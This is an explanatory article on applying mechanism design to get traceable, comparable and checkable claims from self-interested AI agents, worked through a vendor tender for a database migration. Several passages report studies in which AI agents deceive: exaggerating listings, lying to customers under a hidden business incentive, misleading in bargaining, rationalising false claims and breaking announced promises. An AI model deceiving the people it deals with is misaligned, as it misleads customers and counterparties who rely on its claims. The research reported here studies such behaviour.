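# How to get traceable, comparable and checkable claims from self-interested AI agents

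## The problem of relying on interested agents

An AI agent is an AI system that makes statements or acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. Companies have begun to let agents write their sales listings, answer customers and negotiate terms, and the customer may well have an agent too. A seller's agent usually has information the buyer lacks, and it serves its principal better if the buyer hears a flattering account of what is for sale. Mechanism design, a branch of economics that dates from the 1960s, studies how to write rules under which self-interested parties reveal what they know. Researchers are now applying it to language models.

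Suppose an organisation has to move its customer database to a new system. Three vendors, each represented by an AI agent, offer to do the work. Each agent can read its own vendor's records, so it knows how often the vendor has to abandon and reverse a migration, what the job will cost the vendor, and how late the vendor usually finishes. The organisation knows none of this. The true figures are as follows, and a failed migration would cost the organisation €1,000,000 in downtime and repairs.

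| Vendor | Failure rate | Vendor's own cost | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | €90,000 | 1 week |
| B | 6% | €70,000 | 3 weeks |
| C | 15% | €50,000 | 8 weeks |

The organisation is the decision maker, the party that hears the agents and chooses. The figures in the table are private information, which one party has and the others lack. When C's agent writes that 1% of C's migrations fail, it makes a claim, a statement that can be true or false. "Please choose us" is a request and "a world-class team" is praise, and neither gives the organisation anything to test. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) uses nearly the same case, providers competing to migrate a production system, but calls the decision maker the "principal".

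The payoffs alone are enough reason for C's agent to write "1%". In the simulated market of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), a seller earns 4 dollars on an honestly listed high-quality product and 1 dollar on an honestly listed low-quality one, but 6 dollars if it lists the low-quality product as high-quality. The deceived buyer loses 4 dollars. Seller agents also seem to exaggerate when nobody asks them to. In the experiments of *Toolflation* (2026), seller agents with a neutral instruction could rewrite the listings of real data tools, and buyer agents picked a tool from the listings alone. The sellers rewrote the listings in most rounds and came to claim more data fields than the vendors' originals had. Some sellers may go further and invent credentials, a tactic that *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) includes in its simulated trade between restaurants' agents and customers'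 agents.

The organisation cannot change what the agents want, but it can choose the rules they act under. Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Mechanism Design Theory*, 2007). The outcome may include a decision, a payment or a penalty. Sealed tenders and debates before a judge are both mechanisms.

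Economists predict what agents will send by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be useless to the decision maker. For example, if the organisation expects "1%" from every agent, and so ignores the figure and chooses by price, no agent gains by reporting anything else. A mechanism is incentive compatible when honest reporting is in each agent's interest. In the strongest version, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other agents do. In weaker versions, honesty is the best choice only if the others are honest too.

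### Claims that a decision maker can use

A claim is attributable when the decision maker can identify both the agent that made it and the party responsible for it. Suppose a language model summarises the vendors' messages in a briefing that includes the line "Customers report very few failed migrations." The claim could have come from a vendor's agent, a customer or the summarising model, so the decision maker would not know whom to hold responsible if it proved false. An attributable version would be "Vendor B's agent states that Vendor B reversed 6% of the migrations it began in 2025, and Vendor B is responsible for this figure."

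Claims are comparable when they answer the same question, in the same unit and under the same conditions. C's agent might write "We transfer 99.9% of records intact." That could be true even if C reverses 15% of its migrations, and the organisation can't use it to compare C with B. The organisation has to ask every vendor the same question, such as "Of the migrations you began in 2025 on databases larger than one terabyte, what percentage did you reverse?" C's answer is then "15%", which the organisation can compare with B's 6% and A's 2%.

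A checkable claim is one that a stated test or piece of evidence could show to be false. An example is "Of the 200 migrations that C began in 2025, C reversed 30; C's job logs list every one, and the organisation's auditor may read them." The auditor could refute this claim by finding a thirty-first reversal in the logs. "Our migrations rarely fail under normal conditions" is not checkable, because "rarely" doesn't specify a number and the vendor can call any failure abnormal.

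A false claim can still be traceable, comparable and checkable. C's agent can put a false "2 of 200" into the same well-formed sentence, and the form only guarantees that somebody could catch it. Della Penna similarly separates a claim's form from its truth. The providers' free-form reports become records of normalised claims, cited passages and declared assumptions. Unsupported persuasion stays visible to human readers but doesn't count as official evidence.

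### Eliciting preferences

Some private information needs no checking. The organisation wants a good price, and C's true cost matters only because it is the lowest price C would willingly accept. Cost therefore behaves like a preference, and economists have known how to get people to report their preferences honestly since a 1961 paper by William Vickrey.

Vickrey analysed the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) that each bidder's dominant strategy is to bid exactly what the object is worth to them. A buyer can reverse the rule so that the lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid.

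If all three vendors bid their costs, C wins with €50,000 and receives B's €70,000, a profit of €20,000. C gains nothing by bidding €65,000, since it would still win and still receive €70,000. At €75,000 it would lose the contract and the profit with it. B, for its part, could win by bidding €45,000, but it would then receive €50,000 for a job that costs it €70,000. More generally, let $c$ be a vendor's cost, $b$ its bid and $m$ the lowest bid among its rivals. Leaving ties aside, the vendor's profit is

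$$m-c \ \text{ if } b<m, \qquad 0 \ \text{ if } b>m.$$

The vendor's bid determines whether it wins but doesn't affect the price it receives. The vendor wants to win exactly when $m$ exceeds $c$, and bidding $b=c$ makes it win in exactly those cases, even if it knows nothing about its rivals.

Recent auctions extend this idea to text. An advertiser that wants a chatbot to mention its product has preferences over whole replies. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) designed the MOSAIC auction for such preferences in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*. A model drafts several candidate replies, and each advertiser reports how much it values each one. The platform then draws a reply at random, with higher odds for replies that advertisers value more and that an unsponsored model would be more likely to write. The payment rule makes honest reporting a dominant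 strategy.

Dütting and colleagues proposed an earlier design, the token auction, in which advertisers bid for their own language model to produce the next token (a word or word fragment). Soumalias and colleagues object that an advertiser can pay for most of a sentence before a later "not" reverses its meaning, and that advertisers can manipulate the auction by misreporting their models. In *Token-Level Advertising*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since built a token-level auction in which honest reports of value remain optimal at every step of the reply.

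These auctions elicit how much a text is worth to an advertiser but do not test whether it is true. MOSAIC's drafts can draw on descriptions the advertisers write themselves, and Soumalias and colleagues simply stipulate that these should be accurate and easy to verify.

### Eliciting facts

In the vendor example, the second-price auction worked as designed and hired the worst vendor. The organisation pays C €70,000 and faces a 15% chance of losing €1,000,000, so its expected total cost is €220,000. If it hired A at A's own cost of €90,000, the expected total would be €110,000. *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms* (Manelli and Vincent, 1995) found that the usual auction is often inefficient when sellers privately know their quality. *Optimal Procurement Design* (Zhang, 2025) gives custom software as an example, since its stability may stay uncertain until long after the buyer has signed.

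Zhang proposes forbidding bids in the ranges where price competition damages quality most. If the organisation refused every bid below €90,000, all three vendors would bid €90,000 and it would have to choose between them by lot, at an expected total cost of about €167,000. This is cheaper than an auction decided on price alone, but still costs about €57,000 more than knowing the failure rates and hiring A.

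Asking for the failure rates and adding the expected loss to each bid gives C's agent every reason to answer "0%", because that answer wins contracts and carries no penalty.

Economists similarly distinguish private values, which concern only the bidder, from common values, which depend on facts that matter to everyone. The Academy's example is an oil lease. Each company commissions its own geological tests and would revise its estimate if it saw a rival's results, because they are all estimating the same oil deposit. An agent often has both kinds of information, and *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, 2024) shows that the combination is harder to handle than either kind alone.

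Their worked example carries over to the migration. Two agents advise on $x$, the number of weeks for which the old database should keep running beside the new one. The number actually needed is $\omega$, which nobody knows yet, and each agent $i$ has a private signal $s_i$ about it. Each principal would also like the answer to be off by $\theta_i$ weeks, for reasons of its own, so that its payoff is $-(x-\theta_i-\omega)^2$. The choice that maximises the two payoffs together is

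$$x^*=\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}+\mathbb{E}[\omega\mid s_1,s_2],$$

the average of the two biases plus the best forecast from both signals. An agent can tilt this choice by exaggerating $\theta_i$ or by shading $s_i$. A payment that removes the first temptation must have one mathematical form, and a payment that removes the second must have another. Bergemann and colleagues prove that no payment computed from the reports alone can have both, if honesty is to remain each agent's best choice even after it learns what the other one knew.

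Their way out is to wait. If the organisation eventually observes $\omega$ and lets the payments depend on it, honest reporting is an equilibrium again. In one version of the scheme, an honest agent 1 can expect to receive

$$-\tfrac14(\theta_1-\theta_2)^2+\big(\mathbb{E}[\omega\mid s_1,s_2]-\mathbb{E}[\omega\mid s_2]\big)^2 .$$

The first term is what the agent pays for pulling the decision away from what the other principal wants. The second is what it receives for its information, according to how far its signal moved the forecast. If the agent's principal wants two weeks more than the other does, and the agent's signal moved the forecast from six weeks to nine, the agent pays 1 and receives 9.

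Pay-per-click advertising already works somewhat like this, since the charge depends on what users later do. Bergemann and colleagues find that such payments can get advertisers to report honestly both their value per click and their information about click rates, if all advertisers have the same click rate. When each advertiser has its own click rate, advertisers can manipulate the feasible per-click rules. The vendor case looks more like the second situation, because each vendor has its own failure rate and the organisation sees only the migration it bought.

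So a claim about the world needs something beyond the speaker's own word to test it or deter falsehood. The candidates are a later outcome, evidence, an opponent with a reason to object, other agents' reports on the same question, and a penalty for false claims.

### The revelation principle

According to the revelation principle, whatever result a procedure produces in equilibrium, the organisation could get the same result by asking each agent directly for its private information, under rules that give the agent no reason to lie. Several rounds of bargaining and cross-questioning are therefore unlikely to draw out facts that direct questions under such rules would not.

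To prove this, suppose that a vendor with a 6% failure rate does best in an elaborate negotiation by claiming 3%. Now suppose a form and software replace the negotiation. The vendor enters its rate, and the software negotiates as the vendor would have, claiming 3% when the vendor enters 6%. The vendor has no reason to enter a false rate, because the software would then use the strategy of a vendor with a different rate. The vendor could have used that strategy in the original negotiation and would have gained nothing from it.

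Honesty obtained in this way doesn't improve the outcome. The principle is useful for proving impossibility, because if no honest questionnaire can reach a goal, no procedure can. Bergemann and colleagues use it in this way, so their result covers every scheme that relies on messages alone. *Mechanism design* has older limits of the same kind. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions*, a popular account of the 2007 economics prize, describes a seller and a buyer who each privately know what a piano is worth to them. If both are free to walk away, no mechanism can make them trade exactly when the buyer values the piano more. When both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best mechanism has them trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25.

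The principle does not guarantee a good outcome. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that a mechanism with one good equilibrium may also have worse ones, and participants may end up in those. The principle can also fail when agents hold only limited evidence, because an agent then cannot imitate every other agent.

### From the format of a claim to its consequences

A tender for the migration could apply the remedies in roughly the order the organisation would need them. It would first set the format, so that all three agents answer the same question about failures. Each answer would then have to come from an agent with standing, meaning one entitled to make claims about that subject. C's agent can make claims about C's job logs, but the organisation should weigh its claims about A's failure rate differently.

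C can withhold evidence such as a log signed by a third party, but it cannot forge it, and A's agent has good reason to point out that the log is missing. A debate before a judge formalises this rivalry. If the organisation will learn how the migration went, it can reward each agent according to the accuracy of its forecast. If no outcome will ever settle the question, it can score each agent's report by comparing it with what other agents report.

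Any such payment gives agents an incentive to sway the evaluator, since an agent that succeeds can be paid without being accurate. Della Penna's rule is that advice may shape the decision but "must not write its own answer key". In the migration case, payment would depend on hidden tests, execution traces or later audits that the provider's report cannot influence. Della Penna also points out that a deployed system may combine several of these mechanisms. A serious tender probably would, since hidden tests of a finished migration provide little information about the vendors who lost.

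Penalties, such as a forfeited deposit, a damaged reputation or a lawsuit, come last. They can deter false claims even when the organisation checks only a few claims, but an agent may have no assets to pay with and no legal personality. The organisation can collect only if the original record names the vendor responsible for the claim.

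## What unverifiable claims can convey

Before demanding evidence or offering payments, the organisation could ask the agents. Economists call their answers cheap talk, meaning messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the recipient cannot verify. Cheap talk about the failure rates is uninformative because every vendor wants to appear reliable, whatever its true rate.

Cheap talk conveys more information when interests partly coincide. Suppose the organisation has hired B and must decide how long to keep the old database running beside the new one. B's agent knows how many days are necessary, but the organisation knows only that any number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Stopping too early risks losing data, and running both for too long wastes money. B would like 12 days more than necessary so that its engineers need not hurry, but no longer, because it has to maintain both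 systems in the meantime.

### The Crawford–Sobel model

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an expert can convey in a situation like this. In the simplest version of their model, the true state $\omega$ (here the necessary days divided by 100) lies anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The agent sees $\omega$ and sends a message, and the decision maker then chooses an action $a$. Their payoffs are

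$$U_{D}=-(a-\omega)^2,\qquad U_{A}=-(a-\omega-b)^2 .$$

The decision maker wants $a=\omega$ and the agent wants $a=\omega+b$, where $b$ is the agent's bias. In the example $b=0.12$.

The agent cannot credibly report an exact number. If the organisation believed every figure, the agent would add 12 days to the truth. If the organisation learned to subtract 12 days, the agent would add 24. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the agent in effect reports only which of several intervals contains $\omega$. (Their original proof contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired without changing the theorem.)

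The agent's incentives determine where the intervals begin and end. An agent whose $\omega$ lies exactly on the boundary $t$ between two neighbouring intervals must be indifferent between their two messages. If it preferred the upper interval's message, an agent with a slightly lower $\omega$ would also prefer that message and send it, so $t$ would not be the boundary.

The decision maker's best response to a message is the midpoint of the interval. If the lower interval has length $\ell$ and the upper one $\ell'$, the two midpoints are $t-\ell/2$ and $t+\ell'/2$. The boundary agent's ideal action, $t+b$, has to lie halfway between them:

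$$t+b=\frac12\left[\left(t-\frac{\ell}{2}\right)+\left(t+\frac{\ell'}{2}\right)\right]=t+\frac{\ell'-\ell}{4},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \ell'=\ell+4b .$$

Each interval is therefore $4b$ longer than the one below it. The agent is tempted to exaggerate upwards, so high messages have to be vaguer than low ones.

With $N$ intervals, of which the lowest has length $\ell_1$, the lengths must add up to 1:

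$$N\ell_1+2bN(N-1)=1 .$$

Since $\ell_1$ must be positive, $2bN(N-1)$ must be less than 1. The greatest possible number of intervals is

$$N(b)=\left\lceil-\frac12+\frac12\sqrt{1+\frac{2}{b}}\,\right\rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Once the bias reaches a quarter of the whole range, only one interval remains and the agent can convey nothing.

For $b=0.12$ the formula gives two intervals. The lower has length $(1-0.48)/2=0.26$ and the upper has length 0.74. B's agent can credibly say "fewer than 26 days" or "more than 26 days", and the organisation responds with 13 or 63 days. If 20 days are necessary, B would like 32, which is closer to 13 than to 63, so the agent says "fewer than 26 days". If 30 are necessary, B would like 42, which is closer to 63, so the agent says "more than 26 days". Three intervals are impossible because $2\times0.12\times3\times2=1.44$ is more than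 1.

The organisation's typical error (root mean squared error) is then about 19 days, compared with 29 if it had heard nothing. B also loses from the vagueness, because the chosen overlap typically misses B's ideal by about 22 days, compared with 12 if the organisation always learned the truth. B would gain if it could bind its agent to honesty in advance, but it cannot do so with words alone.

### Babbling and confident detail

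B's agent can convey at most two intervals, and it may convey less. If the organisation ignores everything the agent writes, the agent has no reason to make its messages informative, and if they are uninformative, the organisation is right to ignore them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one.

Adding detail doesn't make a message more credible. B's agent might write "Our engineers reviewed 200 comparable migrations and calculated a requirement of 63.4 days." An agent that knew 35 days would do could write the same sentence just as easily. The organisation should therefore read the sentence as "more than 26 days". If it gave extra weight to precise figures or a confident tone, the agent would put them into every message. A log that the organisation's auditor may open does add credibility, because the agent cannot forge it.

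Babbling may be less of a danger for agents that learn by trial and error. In the simulations of *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026), senders trained by reinforcement learning started with pure babbling and eventually learned to send highly informative messages. But the same learning process could keep them from reaching the most informative equilibrium.

### What a second expert changes

Suppose a hosting company also knows how many days are necessary and, like B, wants the overlap to last longer than that. The economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed that the organisation can then learn the exact number by asking both privately and believing the lower figure. If one is honest, the other gains nothing by exaggerating, because the organisation ignores the higher figure. Neither wants to understate the number, because that would shorten the overlap.

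This scheme fails if the two experts agree beforehand to exaggerate by the same amount, because neither then gains by breaking the agreement. Battaglini's 1999 draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* shows that the scheme also fails if the experts have even a tiny chance of being mistaken. If the experts have opposed biases, full disclosure on a single question is possible when the two biases together span no more than half the range of states, but only under contrived rules for interpreting contradictory reports. Small errors also undo the equilibria in which these experts report truthfully.

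Krishna and Morgan also studied the case where the second expert hears the first before speaking. No equilibrium then reveals everything the experts know. Hearing both always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, but if they are biased in the same direction, the organisation gains nothing by hearing both rather than only the less biased one.

Unverifiable claims can convey more when the decision has several dimensions. Suppose the organisation must choose both the overlap and the number of temporary servers. B is biased only about the overlap, and the hosting company, which rents out the servers, is biased only about the servers. The organisation can believe B about the servers and the hosting company about the overlap. B's report then affects only the number of servers, and B wants the same number as the organisation does, so B's agent has no reason to lie.

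Battaglini (2002) proved in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that full disclosure of this kind is almost always possible, however large the conflict of interest. If both experts are biased on both questions, the organisation looks for a trade-off between overlap and servers on which B would make the same choice as it would, and relies on B only for that trade-off. It does the same with the hosting company. In the quadratic version of the model, this approach fails only if the two experts' ideal outcomes lie on one straight line through the organisation's own. Small errors do no damage, because the reports answer different questions and cannot contradict each other.

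Battaglini assumes that both experts know the full state and that the organisation knows which way each is biased. The first assumption fails in the migration tender, because A's agent has never seen C's job logs.

### How much language models reveal

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) put eight language models in the position of B's agent. Each model received the state, its own bias and both payoff formulas, and sent one short message. For each model, a statistical program fitted to its messages and the corresponding states then estimated the state from each message. The study logged 39,569 calls.

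The study measured how informative the messages were using normalised mutual information, the share of the initial uncertainty about the state that the messages remove. It is 1 if they reveal which of 20 equal bins the state falls in and 0 if they carry no information about the state. The averages below exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format too often.

| Bias $b$ | Most intervals possible | Information in that equilibrium | Information from the models |
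|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models became less informative as the bias grew, which the theory predicts, but at $b=0.12$ they still conveyed about 4.5 times as much information as the best equilibrium allows. Telling them to maximise their own payoff instead of stressing honesty made almost no difference. Human subjects in laboratory versions of the game also reveal more than the theory predicts.

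The models mostly reported the true state plus their bias. At $b=0.01$, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. In the migration example, an agent that knew 40 days were necessary would write "52", which is false. A reader who knows that the agent adds 12 days can subtract them and recover the truth, but a reader who takes the figure literally chooses exactly the overlap that B wants. The information scores therefore measure what an experienced reader could recover, even if every message is false.

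Hasani Balyani and colleagues also tested whether the models could play the equilibrium if they were told how many intervals it has. The four models without extended reasoning almost never stated a correct interval. Among the reasoning models, Kimi-K3 and Claude Sonnet 5 stated one in 20 to 64% of their messages, GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 84 to 99%. The researchers calculated these figures after correcting a program that had misread some message formats.

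The models may have recalled a well-known formula instead of working it out. When the hint gave an impossible number of intervals, Gemini 3.5 Flash still stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35% of messages. The other models did so in at most 2%.

The models did not have to sacrifice their own interests to be honest, because the program that read their messages had already learned their habits and could undo any regular exaggeration. Against such a reader, the sender's loss is $b^2$ under full disclosure, or 0.0144 at $b=0.12$, compared with 0.0496 in the two-interval equilibrium. Consistent with this, the hint raised the models' own losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept that their experiment cannot show what the models would do where vagueness benefits them.

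### Honesty that comes from training

Other experiments gave models an incentive to mislead. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents. Each model first answered a neutral question about what a customer was owed, and the test counted only the cases it answered correctly. The model then received a private business reason to deny the claim, but no instruction to lie.

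DeepSeek-V4-Pro made false claims in 52 to 54% of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 made them in less than 2%. All the models faced the same incentive and rules, so the difference must come from the models themselves, most plausibly from their training. Further training towards honesty also reduced the lying. The models lied about as often to customers who were suspicious from the start, but those customers caught many more of the lies.

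Honesty in one task doesn't guarantee honesty in another. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had models haggle over groceries. Each side had a private limit on the price it would accept, but in some rounds one side knew both limits. Another model rated the informed side's honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against its own interest), where 1 meant misleading but technically true. GPT-5.5 told no lies in the customer-service test unless instructed to, but here it scored 1.1 as the informed seller and 1.3 as the informed buyer. The four other models scored between 1.0 and 1.3.

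The agents gained little by misleading the other side. When only the GPT-5.5 seller knew both sides' limits, the buyer still captured 59% of the available gains. Uninformed agents opened with tough offers, and informed agents conceded too much.

An instruction to be honest may not be enough either. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents representing employees sometimes made false claims about how well an employee suited a task. Of 20 agents whose reasoning acknowledged that a claim was false, 18 rationalized the claim before sending it. Adding a sentence that asked for honesty did not resolve the conflict between pursuing the employee's goal and telling the truth.

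Agents also use cheap talk to announce what they will do, and whether they follow through is a separate question from whether they disclose private facts. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* that nine models departed from their announced actions in 56.6% of scenarios, mostly without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. However, the experimenters had assigned the announcements rather than letting the models choose them.

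Announcements that the models write themselves can be useful. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of small models exchanged a non-binding sentence before each round of a repeated game. They switched actions between rounds 18.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% without the messages, and earned more on average.

If an agent's honesty comes from training, further training can remove it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to maximise its bargaining profit, without rewarding deception. The model got better prices, but its honesty fell by 0.35 points on the four-point scale as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller. In one version, the trained seller pushed the average price above the most that the goods were worth to the buyer. A vendor that trained its agent to win contracts would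 create a similar pressure towards dishonesty, and the organisation would see only the agent's messages.

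## Putting claims into a form that can be compared

The organisation cannot rely on the agents to be honest, so it has to test what they write. It can compare vendors only if their agents answer the same question. Suppose vendor B's agent writes, "Since 2023, only 4% of our clients have gone back to their old system." Vendor C's agent writes, "We transfer 99.9% of records intact, and 98% of our completed migrations needed no reversal. We expect yours to go smoothly."

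C's true failure rate is 15% and B's is 6%, but C seems to fail half as often as B. Both agents could be telling the truth. C began 200 migrations in 2025 and reversed 30 of them, 27 before completion and three afterwards. Its figure covers only the 173 it completed, of which 170, or 98%, needed no reversal. B's figure counts clients, so it leaves out any client whose first migration failed and whose second succeeded.

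### From a pitch to a claim record

The organisation can turn each pitch into claim records, structured entries that each contain one claim. It first splits the text into separate claims. C's agent, for example, made two factual claims and one forecast, and a log showing that the records arrived intact would be evidence for only one of the three. The organisation then fills in what each claim is about and marks whatever the agent left out.

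| Field | B's agent | C's agent | What the organisation needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | B's clients | C's completed migrations | All migrations the vendor began |
| Quantity | Share that went back | Share not reversed | Share reversed |
| Unit | % of clients | % of migrations | % of migrations, with both counts |
| Conditions | Missing | Missing | Databases larger than one terabyte |
| Time span | Since 2023 | Missing | Begun in 2025 |
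| Evidence | Missing | Missing | Job logs |

The organisation can't calculate the fourth column from the second and third, so it has to send the question back to the agents. If they answer honestly, B's record now reads "9 of 150, or 6%" and C's reads "30 of 200, or 15%". A vendor's past rate may be a poor guide to an unusual job, so the forecast needs its own record, with a probability in place of "smoothly".

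The counts matter as much as the percentage. A vendor that reverses 15% of its migrations has about a one in five chance of completing ten in a row without a reversal, and its agent could then truthfully report a 0% failure rate.

If a vendor doesn't answer a question, that field should stay blank in the record. A language model used for extraction may fill the gap with a plausible guess, and the organisation would then hold a claim that no vendor made. It also helps to record whether the vendor doesn't know the answer, refuses to give it or considers the question inapplicable.

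Evidence can stop supporting a claim when somebody edits the wording. If C's agent attaches a log to "15% of large migrations" and later deletes "large", the log is still authentic but no longer supports the sentence. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a publication protocol that ties evidence and human approval to one exact version of a text. Each check ends in proof that a requirement is met, a specific counterexample, or a specific finding that nobody can verify whether it is met. The text can be published only if every check ends in proof, so a good result on one check cannot make up for a failure on another.

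### Why vendors avoid comparison

C's agent had good reason to count only completed migrations. Piccione and Spiegler (2011), in *Price Competition under Limited Comparability*, modelled the incentive with two sellers of the same product, which costs nothing to make and is worth 1 to the buyer. Each seller chooses a price and a format for stating it. The buyer starts with one seller at random, perhaps its present supplier. With probability $\pi$, which depends on the two formats, the buyer can compare the prices and takes the lower one. Otherwise it stays where it is. If the prices are $p_L<p_H$, the cheaper and the dearer seller can expect to earn

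$$p_L\,\frac{1+\pi}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad p_H\,\frac{1-\pi}{2}.$$

Easier comparison helps the cheaper seller and hurts the more expensive one. For example, if they charge 0.6 and 0.8, the cheaper seller's earnings rise from 0.3 when the buyer can never compare to 0.6 when it always can, while the other seller's fall from 0.4 to zero.

Suppose the two sellers can quote in dollars or pounds and the buyer cannot convert between them. In equilibrium each seller picks a currency at random, so the buyer can compare prices half the time. A seller that charges the maximum price of 1 sells only if the buyer started there and cannot compare. This happens a quarter of the time, so the seller earns 0.25 on average. All the prices that sellers use in equilibrium must be equally profitable, so 0.25 is each seller's average profit. With ten such currencies it would be 0.45. With only one, the sellers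 would undercut each other until profits reached zero.

Competition returns if the buyer can compare one format with every other, and sellers don't have to be forced to use that format. Suppose some sellers still use other formats. The one with the lowest price would gain by switching, because the buyer could then always compare it with more expensive rivals. It would lose no more buyers to cheaper rivals than before, because they already use the common format and the buyer can already compare them with it. The same argument applies at each higher price, until every seller uses the common format.

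Partial standardisation can backfire by raising sellers' profits. Suppose sellers have three simple formats and five complex ones. A buyer can compare a simple format with any other format 40% of the time, but can never compare two different complex formats. By Piccione and Spiegler's formula, each seller earns 0.35. If a regulator merges the three simple formats into one, each seller's profit rises to 0.375. The merger increases competition among low-price sellers, so more sellers prefer to charge a high price and hide it in a complex format.

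A tender form that vendors may replace with a brochure could have a similar effect. In the model, obscurity is profitable because a buyer who can't compare offers stays with its default seller. An organisation can instead reject any bid that leaves the question unanswered.

Inviting more vendors may not make their claims easier to compare. *Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets* (Carlin, 2009) models sellers who can make their prices more complex, which leaves fewer buyers able to find the cheapest. As the number of sellers grows, each is less likely to be the cheapest and depends more on buyers who cannot tell which seller is cheapest, so sellers add complexity. *Choice Complexity and Market Competition* (Spiegler, 2016) finds the same tendency in the wider family of models it reviews.

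Experiments with people support part of this account. In Beckett's (2024) *Price Complexity in Laboratory Markets*, two sellers competed for two buyers, using either a single price or up to 16 "sub-prices" that the buyer had to add up. The 16 sub-prices raised the average asking price by more than 60% and the average price paid by more than 70%. When one seller set a low price, the other could often profit most by charging more and making the price harder to work out. In a second experiment, complexity raised the prices paid by 69% with two sellers but only 38% with four. Competition therefore helped, although buyers' mistakes rose from about 10% to 20% of purchases.

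A buyer's software agent can add 16 numbers without error, so this kind of complexity should not affect it. But it has no advantage over a person when the vendor has left out the denominator.

### Agent cards and the market for lemons

Agents on open networks already advertise in standard formats that describe how to use their skills but not how often the results are correct. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an agent publishes a card listing its skills. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server publishes a schema for each tool, with a name, a description and the types of input and output.

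Mittal (2026) argues in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that the omission will drive out reliable agents. George Akerlof described the process in 1970 for goods whose quality buyers cannot observe. Buyers pay a price that reflects average quality. A provider that spends money on better models and testing earns no more than one that merely lists the skill, so it stops spending or leaves. Average quality then falls, and so does the price buyers will pay. An agent can contribute to this without meaning to deceive, because language models are poor judges of their own competence.

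Mittal proposes replacing the bare skill in an agent's advertisement with a descriptor. In the paper's example, an agent that summarises legal clauses would state that it is right about 91% of the time on a named test of a given size and date, and less accurate on texts beyond about 8,000 tokens. It would also give its version number and an expiry date 30 days away, since a provider can replace the model without changing the advertisement. The accuracy figure is useful because the test details let a caller repeat the test.

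Such figures matter more when agents delegate to each other. If three agents work in sequence and each is right 85% of the time, the final result is right only $0.85^3$, or about 61%, of the time. This assumes that their errors are independent, which may not hold for agents trained on similar data. The caller cannot estimate this figure if the three agents' cards list the right skills but nothing else.

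A descriptor can still be false. Let $g$ be what an unreliable provider gains by passing as reliable, and $c$ what it must spend or lose to keep up the pretence, including the cost of getting through tests and the business it loses once callers notice. Honest advertising pays when

$$c>g .$$

In the auction described earlier, C made €20,000 by winning the contract. If C could make the same profit by stating a false failure rate, the tests and their consequences would have to cost it more than €20,000 to deter it from lying. A reliable vendor must still be able to afford them. Mittal suggests tasks with known answers, signed results from outside testers (who might post bonds) and a record of past performance. None of these raises $c$ much if nobody can check the task or if a provider can return under a new name.

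Mittal's paper presents an argument rather than measurements. In its simulation, overclaiming collapses once $c$ exceeds $g$, but Mittal set the simulated providers' reliabilities (55% and 92%) and used no language models.

### Comparing whole cases

Claim records let the organisation compare one figure at a time, but one claim can also strengthen or weaken another. For example, B's 6% is less reassuring if B has never worked with the organisation's old software. An argument graph represents these relations by linking each statement to the statements it supports or attacks. It also gives each statement a starting weight between 0 and 1.

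Gorur, Rago and Toni (2026), in *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, used graphs of this kind to combine the views of several language models. A formula first pools all the attackers of a statement, and separately all its supporters. Arguments with strengths $v_1,\dots,v_n$ have a pooled strength of $1-(1-v_1)\cdots(1-v_n)$. If the statement starts at $v_0$, and its pooled support and attack are $v_s$ and $v_a$, its final strength is

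$$\sigma=\begin{cases}v_0+(1-v_0)(v_s-v_a) & \text{if } v_s\ge v_a,\\[2pt] v_0-v_0(v_a-v_s) & \text{if } v_s<v_a.\end{cases}$$

For example, the claim "B will complete this migration without reversing it" might start with a neutral score of 0.5. B's record supports it with strength 0.8. Two arguments attack it: B has never worked with the old software (0.4), and its lead engineer has just left (0.3). Their pooled strength is $1-0.6\times0.7=0.58$. The support exceeds this by 0.22, so the claim's final score is $0.5+0.5\times0.22=0.61$.

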